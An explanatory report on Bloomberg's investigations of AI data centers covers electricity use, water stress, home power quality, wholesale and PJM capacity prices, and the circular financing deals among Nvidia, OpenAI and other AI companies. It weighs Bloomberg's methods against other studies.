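# Bloomberg's reporting on AI data centers, electricity demand and fears of an AI bubble

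## What has Bloomberg reported about AI data centers, and how?

A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. AI data centers hold specialized chips that train AI models and run them for users. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris that compiles energy statistics, reported in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) that data centers of every kind used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts world consumption that year at 28,600 TWh, so data centers used about 1.7% of it. Their consumption rose 17% in 2025, and at sites built for AI it rose 50%.

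Bloomberg, the financial news and data company based in New York, began investigating in 2024 how the growth of AI data centers affects electricity grids. It later turned to how the companies behind that growth pay for it. Several parts of the company publish on the subject, and other outlets often credit them all as "Bloomberg". Bloomberg News is the newsroom, and its reporters carried out the investigations described here. Bloomberg Opinion publishes columnists' own views. BloombergNEF (BNEF), a research arm separate from the newsroom, publishes energy forecasts.

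The main investigations are these:

| Date | Subject | What reporters used |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Data centers' demand and the supply of renewable power | Data center sites and national electricity generation by fuel |
| December 2024 | Distorted electricity in homes | Data center sites and readings from sensors in homes |
| May 2025 | Water | Data center sites and ratings of water stress |
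| September 2025 | Electricity prices | Data center sites and wholesale price records |
| October 2025 | Circular deals among AI companies | Announced investments and purchases |

Wholesale prices are what utilities and traders pay for electricity at a point on the grid, before delivery costs and retail charges. In a circular deal, a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees a customer that buys its products. 10/12 Industry Report's *AI has a big energy appetite* summarizes a later Bloomberg story with a forecast that US data centers will need 194 gigawatts by 2035 and use about a fifth of the country's electricity.

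The Online News Association, a professional body for digital journalists, named the two 2024 investigations a finalist in its Online Journalism Awards, in the category for technology reporting by large newsrooms. The Online Journalism Awards' *The Hidden Power Costs of AI* includes Bloomberg's own account of how it did the work. It is the best short description of the method, but it is a contest entry, and Bloomberg chose the adjectives, such as "definitive" and "alarming".

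### Joining two datasets on a map

All the investigations in the table except the one on deals follow the same procedure. Reporters start with a commercial database from DC Byte, a market research firm, that gives the location and power capacity of each data center, including those planned but not yet built. They then match it by location to a second dataset and map the result. In June 2024 they matched by country, comparing the capacity of each country's data centers with the electricity the country generates from each fuel. For the investigations of power quality and prices, they needed a much finer match, between each data center and the homes or grid points around it.

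Joining data this way can show where large loads are relative to something else and how much capacity is involved, but it can't establish cause by itself. A home with distorted power may be near both a data center and an aging substation that would have distorted its power anyway. To separate the two effects, a researcher needs readings from before the data center opened or from similar places without one.

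The result also depends on who is on the list. *Compute at Scale* (2023), an industry overview, estimates with 70% confidence that there are between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers worldwide.

Only 335 to 1,325 of them draw more than 10 megawatts (a megawatt is a thousandth of a gigawatt). Any database of about 7,000 sites therefore misses many small ones, which probably distorts the building count more than the total power. Most listed sites are also not AI data centers. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) classes 391 facilities as AI-oriented by 2030. These are only 4% of the facilities it identifies but account for 29% of their power capacity.

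Bloomberg's water investigation of May 2025 is the simplest use of the method. It found that more than two-thirds of the data centers built since 2022 are in water-stressed regions, and that at least 59 more will be built in such parts of the US by 2028, according to TechRepublic's *AI Data Centers Boom is Draining Water From Drought-Prone Areas* (2025). NextDraft's *Thirst Trap* quotes a passage in which experts told Bloomberg that developers had chosen places with ample energy and favorable regulation, which are often dry. The two-thirds figure looks high. According to a report by the water technology company Xylem, which The Information summarized, 40% of all the world's data centers are in areas of high or extremely high water stress, though the two analyses may use different thresholds.

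Some of the figures changed when they were repeated. TechRepublic reports about 160 new AI data centers in three years across the whole US, while the Environmental Law Institute's *AI's Cooling Problem* reports the same number for places with scarce water. Bloomberg's awards entry describes the global two-thirds as "the vast majority". A site's location also doesn't show how much water it uses. TechRepublic quotes an IEA estimate that a 100-megawatt data center can use up to 2 million liters a day, but a closed cooling loop avoids the evaporation that accounts for much of such use. Data centers use a small share of water in the US and worldwide, but the World Bank warns that clusters of them can compete with other local needs.

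### The June 2024 investigation

Bloomberg published "AI Is Already Wreaking Havoc on Global Power Systems" on June 21, 2024. Part of the article describes a 200,000-square-foot data center in northern Virginia that the company DataBank expected to use as much energy as 30,000 homes. A large technology company had leased the whole building and moved its servers in before the electricity was on. James Mathes, who manages some of DataBank's sites, said, "Right now, it's like a blank check for AI," in a passage quoted by the news platform Nordot.

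Bloomberg reported more than 7,000 data centers built or in development worldwide, up from 3,600 in 2015. If they ran around the clock, they would need about 508 TWh of electricity a year, more than Italy or Australia generates. Bloomberg forecast that demand would more than triple in ten years, to 1,580 TWh a year by 2034, more than India used. Salon's *Power-hungry AI boom making power grids dirtier, less reliable* (2024) cited another Bloomberg figure, that demand had risen more than sevenfold since 2008, even as chips became more efficient.

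Other forecasts were national. According to the notes for a companion podcast, Bloomberg's *AI’s Insatiable Needs Wreak Havoc on Power Systems*, data centers' share of US power would rise from 3% in 2022 to 8% in 2030, and their demand in Sweden would roughly double over the decade. In *Data Center Power Pain for All*, Nieboer discussed a Bloomberg chart of expected growth in 20 countries between 2022 and 2034, and took it to mean that shortages would be more the norm than the exception.

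Technology companies had been describing their data centers as green, and reporters used the joined data to test that claim country by country. They found that in Ireland, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, among others, the planned data centers running at full capacity would need more electricity than the country's entire renewable supply.

These figures use two kinds of unit. A gigawatt (GW) measures the rate of energy use, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) measures an amount of energy. A year has 8,760 hours, so a constant draw of one gigawatt uses 8.76 TWh a year. The 1,580 TWh for 2034 is therefore an average draw of about 180 GW, and the 508 TWh for the sites on the 2024 list is an average of 58 GW.

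Bloomberg's forecast of 1,580 TWh by 2034 is broadly consistent with the IEA's projections. In April 2026, the IEA projected that data centers would use 950 TWh in 2030, close to the 945 TWh in the base case that *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) sets out. By November, the agency's figure was roughly 1,000 TWh in its Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Reaching 1,580 TWh by 2034 from that level would take growth of about 12% a year, slower than the roughly 16% a year that the IEA's path implies up to 2030.

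Such forecasts have a poor record, though. BloombergNEF's *Generative AI the Power and the Glory* cites a 2015 prediction by two Huawei researchers that data centers would use up to 1,700 TWh by 2022. The IEA's estimate for 2022 was 460 TWh, according to RANE's *In the U.S., the AI Revolution Could Create Localized Power Crunches* (2024).

### Why "full capacity" matters

A data center's capacity is the most power it can draw, and actual use is lower. Operators fill their buildings with servers gradually and often ask for a bigger grid connection than they need at first, as the IEA points out. One gigawatt of capacity used at 60% consumes 5.3 TWh a year instead of 8.76. Suppose a country has 7 TWh of renewable electricity a year and one planned gigawatt of data centers. A headline saying the data centers will use more than the renewable supply would be true at full capacity, but at 60% they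 would use about three-quarters of it.

The IEA also expects developers to abandon some of the planned sites. The comparison uses a past year's renewable supply for future data centers, and the country may have built more wind and solar farms by the time they open.

Saudi Arabia shows most clearly why Bloomberg's comparison with renewable supply needs caution. The country has generated nearly all its electricity from oil and gas, so even a modest number of data centers would exceed its renewable supply. In a study for the Saudi energy research center KAPSARC, Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues estimate that under high growth the country could pass 4 GW of data centers by 2030, with AI data centers using up to 11% of national electricity. That would be a heavy load for a grid to take on in a few years. For a planner, the share of total electricity is more useful than a comparison with a renewable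 supply that was close to zero. Bloomberg's finding helps test claims that these countries' data centers are green, but it is a poor guide to how much electricity they will use.

The worldwide ceiling of 508 TWh looks too low. It was what every site on the list, built or planned, would use if it always ran at full capacity. Yet actual consumption reached 485 TWh in 2025, and no fleet of data centers runs at full capacity all the time. Either the list missed a good deal of existing capacity or developers quickly added sites that were not yet on it, and probably both.

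### Hot spots or a national trend

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a paper on a Stanford University website, the longtime energy-efficiency analyst Amory Lovins (2025) objected to most media coverage of the subject. He wrote that growth in electricity use was "real in a few hotspots, but was widely misreported as a national trend". US grid electricity fell in 2023 and rose 2% in 2024, while data centers' share of it went from 4.4% to 4.5%. Worldwide, new data centers accounted for only about 5% of the growth in electricity use in 2024, and Lovins expected them to account for 5–10% of it up to 2030.

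According to this account, forecasters had extrapolated from places like Northern Virginia, where contracts for new data centers came to 40 GW, about eight times the existing load, though many of the proposed sites would never open. Lovins recalled the US coal industry's 1999 claim that information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020. Power companies built hundreds of unneeded plants, and investors lost money.

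The paper does not name the June 2024 investigation, and it even links to Bloomberg's power-quality investigation to support its remark that huge new loads may be degrading supply for other customers. But the objection applies to any article that generalizes from crowded grids in Virginia to a crisis in global power systems, as Bloomberg's headline did.

Newer figures support Lovins's claim globally but not for the United States. According to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*, data centers accounted for 70 TWh of the roughly 800 TWh growth in global electricity demand in 2025. That is about 9%, nearly double the share Lovins gave for 2024. The share rose partly because total growth was higher in 2024, when heat waves pushed it up. The same 70 TWh would have been about 6% of 2024's growth.

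Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reported that the IEA expects world electricity consumption to rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030. Data centers' consumption would rise from 485 TWh to between 950 and 1,000 TWh, accounting for 9% or 10% of the worldwide increase, which is at the upper end of Lovins's range.

The IEA estimates that data centers contributed around half of the growth in US electricity use in 2025. Lovins had thought about a quarter plausible for the rest of the decade. Half of a country's growth is a national trend in the ordinary sense, though this is only one year of data and a cold winter also pushed up demand that year.

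Lovins also relied on efficiency, expecting the energy needed for each AI response to fall by perhaps 75% a year. The IEA reports an even faster fall, at least tenfold annually in recent years. Total energy use still rose because more people used AI, and they used it for heavier work. Generating video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a simple text query. Ian Buck, Nvidia's head of accelerated computing, had conceded a similar point to Bloomberg in June 2024. Buck said more powerful chips let a customer buy fewer of them, but the number of AI projects would probably grow too: "People like to fill their data centers."

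AI capacity is also concentrated in hot spots. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* identifies 13.8 GW of AI-oriented capacity worldwide in 2024. The US had 9.2 GW of this, just over half of it in Texas, Virginia and Tennessee. People who live near those sites share a grid with far more of this load than the national average.

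## Do data centers worsen and raise the price of their neighbors' electricity?

In December 2024, Bloomberg investigated whether data centers worsen the quality of their neighbors' electricity, and in September 2025, whether they raise its price. The evidence that they raise prices is much stronger, at least for the grid that PJM operates, which is the largest in the US and includes Northern Virginia. Reporters also found a striking geographic pattern in power quality, but nobody has shown that data centers cause it.

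### What the home sensors recorded

The voltage in an American wall socket should follow a smooth wave that repeats 60 times a second. Many electronic devices draw current in short pulses, though, and the pulses push the voltage out of shape for other customers on the same wires. Engineers treat the misshapen wave as the sum of a clean 60-hertz wave, the fundamental, and smaller waves at multiples of that frequency, the harmonics. Total harmonic distortion (THD) measures how large the harmonics are relative to the fundamental:

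THD = √(V₂² + V₃² + V₄² + …) ÷ V₁

Here V₁ is the voltage of the fundamental, and V₂, V₃ and so on are the voltages of the harmonics. Suppose a 120-volt supply has one harmonic of 8 volts and another of 6 volts. Their squares add up to 100, whose square root is 10, so the THD is 10 ÷ 120, or 8.3%. Under industry standards, THD should stay below 8%, according to Whisker Labs, the Maryland company that makes the sensors Bloomberg relied on.

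Whisker Labs developed its Ting sensors to help prevent electrical fires in homes, but they also record the quality of the incoming power. Reporters matched the readings with DC Byte's list of data centers. heise online's *AI energy hunger* reports that they used readings from about 770,000 sensors, taken from February to October 2024. More than half of the homes with the worst distortion were within 20 miles of a major data center, and more than three-quarters of the distorted readings came from within 50 miles of one. About 3.7 million Americans live in the worst-affected areas. Bloomberg warned that distorted power could ruin appliances and that voltage spikes could start fires.

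Data centers are a plausible source of harmonics. *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (Dhakal, Chamana and colleagues, 2026) describes how power reaches the chips through rectifiers, backup power systems and server power supplies, all of them electronic, and the cooling equipment can add more harmonics. But it warns that two sites with the same peak demand can affect a grid quite differently, depending on their controls and on how strong the grid is where they connect. Much of what engineers know about harmonics damaging transformers and cables comes from other electronic loads. The largest campuses usually connect to high-voltage lines through their own substations, so a house a mile away may be much farther away electrically.

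### Why the map can't show the cause

Data centers tend to be near cities, as do people and their sensors. A circle with a 50-mile radius covers almost 8,000 square miles, enough to include a whole metropolitan area. Interpreting the three-quarters figure requires knowing what share of all the sensors was inside those circles, but neither heise online nor Semafor's *AI data centers exacerbate US domestic power issues* (2024) gives that share.

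If 750 of 1,000 home sensors were within 50 miles of a data center, and 2% of homes had distorted power regardless of location, 15 of the 20 homes with distorted power would be near a data center. That is three-quarters, even with no effect from data centers. The 20-mile finding is harder to explain this way because the circles are much smaller, but dense cities also have older equipment and more electronics per mile of wire, which could distort power.

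Whisker Labs' later statements also suggest that the national pattern may depend heavily on greater Chicago, where something peculiar to the local grid could produce the same map. In CBS News' *Illinois ComEd customers may be paying for electrical waste, company says*, the company's chief executive, Bob Marshall, said that fewer than 2% of homes across the country usually have distorted power, but 40% of homes in Chicago do. Denver had a similar but milder pattern. By then the company had nearly a million sensors, about 51,000 of them in greater Chicago. If the 40% applies to all of those, about 20,000 Chicago sensors were recording distorted power, more than in the rest of the country combined. These figures are rounded and date from after Bloomberg's study.

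The utility there, ComEd, rejects the readings. It told CBS News that the sensors measure electrical signals in the home, not the grid or its reliability, and that the industry does not recognize many of Whisker Labs' metrics. It also said the company had refused to share its methodology or original data, and called the claim that harmonics inflate bills "unsubstantiated". Other utilities and grid operators told Bloomberg that their own measurements were within industry standards.

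Marshall replied that the distortion must come from the grid because whole communities have it. That is a reasonable argument against blaming one household's faulty appliance, but neighbors may have bought similar equipment or may share an overloaded transformer unrelated to any data center. Marshall accepted that the readings do not identify a source: "We can't speak to the cause."

ComEd is right that a sensor in a living room is a poor way to locate the source of a disturbance. But a utility could test fairly cheaply whether a data center is the source by putting approved meters at the data center's connection and at nearby substations, then checking whether distortion rises and falls with the data center's load.

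### Before and after new AI models

Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian (2026), in *Certificates without Electrons*, tested more directly whether AI data centers worsen power quality. They compared utilities with and without AI data centers in their territory, before and after the release of major AI models. This method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at utilities without the data centers from the change at utilities with them. For example, if a score for bad power rises by 0.40 where there are AI data centers and by 0.05 elsewhere, the estimated effect is 0.35. Population density hardly changes from month to month, so comparing each utility with its own past removes most of the distortion that density causes in the map.

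Their sample covered 71 utilities and 1,136 utility-months (one utility observed for one month). After model releases, a Whisker Labs index that combines surges, sags, brownouts and outages worsened by 0.3795, against an average of 0.52. They equate this with an average customer going from about one outage a year to between 1.5 and 2.

The effect on total harmonic distortion (THD) was much smaller. The study interprets its coefficient as a rise of 0.0625 percentage points in the share of readings above a threshold of 0.8, or about six more readings in every 10,000. The threshold has no stated unit, but if it is 0.8%, it is a tenth of the industry limit. So the study's large effect is on outages and surges, while Bloomberg mapped harmonic distortion.

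The index improved by 0.122 at utilities where data centers had their own generators and worsened by 0.228 at the others. This fits the researchers' theory that on-site plants absorb sudden swings in demand before they reach the grid. But they count only 87 data centers with on-site generation, against 12,401 without. The overall estimate of 0.3795 is also larger than either group's, although an average of the two should fall between them. The size of the effect evidently depends a good deal on how the researchers set up the comparison.

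Golden and colleagues did not observe how much electricity the data centers used. They used model release dates as a rough substitute, because training happens before a release and use builds up afterward. They usually don't know which building ran a model, so they link it to all of the developer's AI data centers. When they shuffled the dates and locations at random, the effect disappeared, so it is probably not due to chance. Something else that increased faster in the same places, such as construction, could still be responsible.

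The study also cannot settle the dispute with the utilities, because its power-quality data came from Whisker Labs too. A sensor that always reads slightly high would not distort a before-and-after comparison, but the objection that a home sensor isn't measuring the grid would remain.

### What a 267% rise means

For its September 2025 investigation, Bloomberg examined wholesale electricity prices at tens of thousands of US locations, using records from Grid Status, an energy data firm. Semafor reported in *AI data centers drive surge in US electricity costs* (2025) that prices in some places near data centers were as much as 267% higher than five years earlier. Wholesale prices differ from place to place because power lines have limited capacity. When the lines into an area are full, the grid operator has to run more expensive plants nearby, which raises the local price.

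A 267% increase multiplies a price by 3.67, so $20 per megawatt-hour becomes about $73. This was the largest increase among tens of thousands of locations, so it is a poor guide to the typical one. It also reflects everything else that affected prices over those five years. The starting year was 2020, when the pandemic had reduced demand and natural gas was unusually cheap.

A comparison between places gives a much lower number. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026) cites an analysis that compared areas near data centers with areas more than 150 miles away. Being near a data center was associated with increases of up to 20% in local wholesale prices. The paper is a research review for Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, with support from Google's charitable arm, Google.org. Distant areas may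 differ in other ways, but this comparison is a better guide than the 267% to what data centers add, because fuel prices changed in both places.

Golden and colleagues also estimated price effects in PJM. Their largest estimate was 25%, in ComEd's zone, but that figure is hard to accept. They calculate the effect by dividing the percentage rise in demand by the supply elasticity, which is the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises 1%. For ComEd they report an elasticity of 31.64 and a price effect of 25.39%, which together imply that demand rose by about 800%. At least one of the numbers must be wrong or in a different unit.

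The wholesale price is also only part of a household bill. If wholesale power makes up $50 of a $150 bill, a 267% increase passed on in full would raise the bill by 89%, to about $284. But utilities buy much of their power in advance and pass on changes slowly. Tom's Hardware's *Data center boom sends some wholesale electricity prices soaring up to 267%* describes Kevin Stanley, whom Bloomberg interviewed. He lives on disability payments, and his electricity costs had risen 80% in three years. Cases like his show the hardship that higher bills can cause, but not how much of the increase came from data centers.

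### PJM's capacity auctions

The best evidence that data centers cost other customers money comes from PJM's capacity auctions. Besides buying electricity, PJM pays power plants to promise to be available in a future year. It forecasts peak demand, adds a safety margin and accepts offers until it has enough. Every accepted plant receives the same price, normally that of the most expensive accepted offer. The price was $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2024, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), and more than nine times as high the next year.

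Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates what each auction would have cost without data centers in the demand forecast. The table combines New Jersey's prices with the monitor's estimates, which the trade publication Utility Dive reported in successive articles. The first row's costs are the monitor's two-auction totals minus the second auction's costs.

| Year beginning in June | Price per megawatt-day | Total auction cost | Due to data centers | Share |
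|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

Over the four auctions, data centers added $29.4 billion, or 46% of the total. Bloomberg's *Largest US Grid Costs Rose $7.3 Billion Due to Data Centers* (2025) correctly reported the monitor's finding for the second auction. But it said data centers added $16.1 billion over the first two, which is the total cost of the second auction. The monitor's figure was $16.6 billion.

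Caps held down prices in the last three auctions. A cap also limits how much extra cost the monitor can attribute to data centers, so the falling share doesn't mean the pressure on prices has eased. Without a cap, the auction for 2026 would have cost $19.3 billion, according to Monitoring Analytics (2026).

Most of this money is for data centers that don't exist yet. Utility Dive reported that $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in the auction for 2027 was for data centers that had not been built but might open in time. Over the first three auctions, forecast data centers accounted for $21.3 billion of the $23.1 billion. If developers delay or cancel some of them, customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed.

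The auction totals overstate what customers pay. Many utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts, and PJM (2026) notes that the auction price doesn't affect the demand they cover this way. $7.3 billion spread over the 67 million people PJM serves is about $109 each for the year, and businesses, including the data centers, would pay part of that.

In an industry-funded analysis, *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*, Beer, Chan and colleagues (2026) estimate that growing demand, mainly from data centers, caused about half of the jump in the capacity price for 2025, and that retiring power plants and changes in PJM's rules caused the rest. The monitor attributes more to data centers, 63% of that auction's cost. Data centers were a major cause on either estimate, and the two results don't really conflict. When supply is nearly exhausted, removing any one of several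 pressures would bring the price down sharply, so their separate effects can add up to more than 100%.

### Why rates fell in some places with many data centers

Beer and colleagues wrote their report for the consultancy Energy and Environmental Economics (E3). The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for it and reviewed it before publication. They examined 11 quantitative studies and found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers in the past. An earlier E3 study, for the Virginia legislature's audit commission, had found no shift of costs onto households there. Another E3 study, of Amazon data centers in four utilities' territories, found that the average site paid $3.4 million more than it cost to serve.

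The funding is a reason to check these conclusions against other work, some of which supports them. Researchers at the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also found that retail rates tended to rise less in states where demand grew more, except in PJM. The consulting firm Bates White found the smallest rate increases in states with the largest growth in demand, such as Texas and Virginia, and the largest in states where demand fell, such as California and New York. Rhodium Group, a research firm, also finds that demand growth is associated with lower prices nationally, but that planned data centers have already raised prices in PJM.

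Comparisons between states have much the same weakness as Bloomberg's map. California's rates rose partly because its utilities spent heavily on preventing wildfires. High rates then encourage households to install solar panels and companies to build elsewhere, so rising prices can be a cause of falling demand as well as a result of it. National averages don't point to a crisis either. According to the laboratory's latest update, reported by Utility Dive (2026), average retail prices after inflation were 3% higher than in 2019 and 6% lower than in 2010.

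Data centers can lower rates in one place and raise them in another, depending on how much the utility has to spend to serve them. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year for plants and wires and sells 20 TWh. Its fixed costs are 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and fuel adds 4 cents, for a total of 9. New data centers then buy another 5 TWh. If the existing plants and wires can handle it, fixed costs fall to 4 cents per kilowatt-hour and the total falls to 8. If the utility has to spend another $600 million a year on new equipment and spreads the cost evenly over all its sales, the total rises to 10.4 cents. In this example, rates go up once the new equipment costs more than $250 million a year.

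A capacity auction raises the cost of scarcity further because the higher price applies to every plant, not just the new ones. If a grid buys 100 gigawatts at $30 per megawatt-day, it pays about $1.1 billion a year. If data centers then add 5 gigawatts of demand and the resulting shortage raises the price to $270, the bill rises to about $10.3 billion, and the data centers pay less than 5% of it. High prices are supposed to attract new power plants that bring the price back down, but plants and transmission lines take years to build.

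Both sets of findings can be true, and which one applies depends mostly on whether the grid has spare capacity. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Drivers of Electricity Prices and Load Growth in the United States* concludes that demand growth has rarely coincided with price increases where supply is adequate. But the favorable evidence mostly covers 2019 to 2024, when many grids still had spare capacity. Rivera Rivota and colleagues note that prices rose in 2025 in both Virginia and Texas, where inflation-adjusted prices had been falling.

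Regulators also decide who pays for new equipment. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite an analysis that found customers in seven PJM states were charged $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects to connect data centers. Many data centers buy power under confidential contracts, so outsiders often can't check whether the data centers cover their costs. Regulators have begun to respond with special tariffs for large customers. Beer and colleagues count 38 since 2018, 30 of them from 2025 and 2026.

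In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases that their data centers cause. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies can't keep that promise under PJM's current rules, because everyone buys capacity in the same auction. Bowring wants data centers to arrange their own generation, or to buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. The companies would then bear the cost of scarcity and of any capacity they ordered but did not use.

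## What did the chart of circular deals show, and what became of the deals?

AI companies can keep their promise to pay for new power plants and grid connections only if they have the money. In October 2025, Emily Forgash and Agnee Ghosh reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Nvidia Fuel $1 Trillion AI Market With Circular Deals* that companies selling chips and computing power were investing in the companies that buy them. An accompanying chart showed each company as a circle and each investment or purchase of chips or cloud services as an arrow. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was at the center, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was close by.

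The chart became better known than the article. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright lawsuits, reported that the chart had 4 million views on X within days, not counting copies other people posted. It went out of date almost at once, because the chipmaker Broadcom announced its own deal with OpenAI on the day that FlowingData, a site about data graphics, shared the chart.

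The economics blogger Noah Smith quoted the main deals at length, as Smith (2025), in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*, set out to judge how dangerous they were:

| Companies | Investment | Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and OpenAI | Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI | OpenAI would fill its data centers with millions of Nvidia chips |
| AMD and OpenAI | OpenAI could become one of AMD's largest shareholders | OpenAI would install AMD chips worth tens of billions of dollars |
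| Oracle and OpenAI | None | OpenAI would pay Oracle $300 billion for data center capacity |
| Oracle and Nvidia | None | Oracle was spending billions on Nvidia chips for those data centers |
| CoreWeave and OpenAI | CoreWeave had given OpenAI $350 million of its shares | OpenAI would buy up to $22.4 billion of cloud services |
| CoreWeave and Nvidia | None in the passage Smith quoted | Nvidia would buy $6.3 billion of cloud services from CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips |

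Oracle's contract with OpenAI is an ordinary sale on its own, but it is part of a circle because Oracle spends some of the money OpenAI pays it on Nvidia chips, and Nvidia invests in OpenAI.

In its deal with OpenAI, AMD granted its customer warrants, which are rights to buy AMD shares at a set price. OpenAI can use more of the warrants as it installs more AMD chips, and could end up with about 10% of the company. This works like a volume discount, except that AMD's shareholders bear the cost by owning a smaller part of the company.

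### What the arrows left out

The chart uses the same arrow for signed contracts and plans that were only announced. OpenAI's agreement with Oracle was a contract, but Nvidia's $100 billion was in a letter of intent, a statement of planned terms that usually doesn't bind either side to complete the deal.

The amounts also cover different periods. If a $300 billion deal were spread evenly over five years, for example, the buyer would pay $60 billion a year, which is still a very large sum.

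Adding up the chart's arrows counts some money twice. If OpenAI pays Oracle $10 billion and Oracle spends $6 billion of that on Nvidia chips, the two arrows add up to $16 billion, though only $10 billion has left OpenAI. The chart also leaves out the people and businesses that pay to use AI. Because it shows only companies that trade with one another, it would look like a closed loop no matter how much money came in from outside.

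It is also hard to know whether companies are charging market prices when the buyer and seller own parts of each other. Tax specialists interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *Circular AI Deals Threaten to Trip Transfer Pricing Rules* (2026) warned that tax agencies might start treating such companies as related. The companies could then have to show that they charge each other what unrelated companies would pay.

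### How much of a sale can be the seller's own money?

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a customer, which then buys $35 billion of its chips. At most 29% of the sale is the chipmaker's own money coming back, and less if the customer spends part of the investment on salaries or buildings. The other $25 billion has to come from the customer's revenue, other investors or lenders.

If the customer later fails, the chipmaker loses its $10 billion stake and the future sales it expected from that customer, but it may still have made money on the deal. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* puts Nvidia's profit margin at 75%. At that margin, the chips cost $8.75 billion to make. The chipmaker has taken in $35 billion and spent $18.75 billion, including its stake, so it is $16.25 billion ahead. The people who provided the other $25 billion bear most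 of the immediate loss.

This is an important difference from the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers lent telecom companies money to buy the equipment. If the chipmaker in the example had lent its customer the whole $35 billion and the customer had failed before repaying any of it, the chipmaker would have recorded $35 billion in sales, received nothing and lost the $8.75 billion it spent making the chips. When telecom companies went bankrupt after 2000, their suppliers lost the loans and the customers.

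The comparison with telecom recurs in most discussions of circular deals, including a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks. Lee (2026) summarizes the bulletin in *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가*, a Korean explainer on AI circular deals, and notes another difference, that the equipment makers were lending to telecom firms with no revenue, while OpenAI has substantial revenue. That makes OpenAI a better customer, though it has also promised to spend far more than it earns.

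A supplier's investment is therefore less risky for the supplier than a loan for the full price. A guarantee is closer to the loan, because it makes the supplier liable for some of what others lent. Nvidia's dealings with OpenAI moved in that direction during 2026.

### From a $100 billion investment to a $105 billion guarantee

The $100 billion letter of intent never became a contract. Lee reports that in February 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the plan as an investment in stages that would not exceed that amount. Nvidia instead bought about $30 billion of OpenAI shares that year. According to Lee, Nvidia's accounts show that its stakes in private companies rose from $22.3 billion in late January to $51.2 billion in late July. That increase is consistent with a purchase of that size, though it also includes other investments and changes in value.

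In July, Axios reported that Nvidia was considering a much larger commitment, a $250 billion guarantee for an OpenAI data center in southern Ohio. It also described a possible separate deal to finance OpenAI's purchase of $350 billion of Nvidia chips. With Nvidia's guarantee, the data center's developer could borrow more cheaply than it could on OpenAI's credit alone.

Investors disliked the idea, and Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% in a morning. The annual cost of insuring its debt for five years rose from 0.40% to 0.82% of the amount insured, according to an investment manager quoted in The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*.

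The deal Nvidia signed on August 17 was smaller, capped at $105 billion, and had different terms. SB Energy, a company backed by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will build and own the data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia guarantees the buildings' value, not the rent (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*). It owes money only if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. SB Energy must then try to find another tenant at the same price and, if it can't, try to sell. Nvidia covers whatever shortfall remains.

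If Nvidia had guaranteed a value of $10 billion for one building, for example, and SB Energy could sell it for only $6 billion, Nvidia would pay $4 billion. OpenAI has agreed to repay anything Nvidia pays, but that promise wouldn't be worth much if OpenAI had just defaulted. The buildings might also be hard to sell. If OpenAI had failed because demand for AI was weak, other possible tenants would probably be cutting back too, and Nvidia would have to pay just as its own sales were falling.

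In return, Nvidia will be the only supplier of AI chips for the first 4.25 gigawatts of the site, with an option on the remaining 3.75. According to Nvidia (2026), it is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, whose shareholders already included SoftBank and OpenAI. OpenAI will therefore rent from a company it partly owns, and Nvidia will own part of the same company while also acting as guarantor and chip supplier.

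SoftBank is also one of OpenAI's largest investors. On October 1 it sent OpenAI $10 billion it had raised by selling bonds in September, Lee reports. OpenAI can use the money to pay rent to a SoftBank company and to buy chips from Nvidia. This arrangement is more circular than anything in the October 2025 table, but the cash came from bondholders who are not part of it.

Nvidia can probably afford the guarantee. It returned $26 billion to shareholders in the quarter that ended in July, so the full $105 billion equals about a year of payments at that rate. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said the obligations take effect in phases as the data centers become ready for use, and the first should begin in the fiscal year that starts in early 2028, according to the market analysts Jon Peddie Research. Nvidia's guarantees on other companies' data center leases total at most $3.5 billion.

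### Oracle, CoreWeave and newer deals

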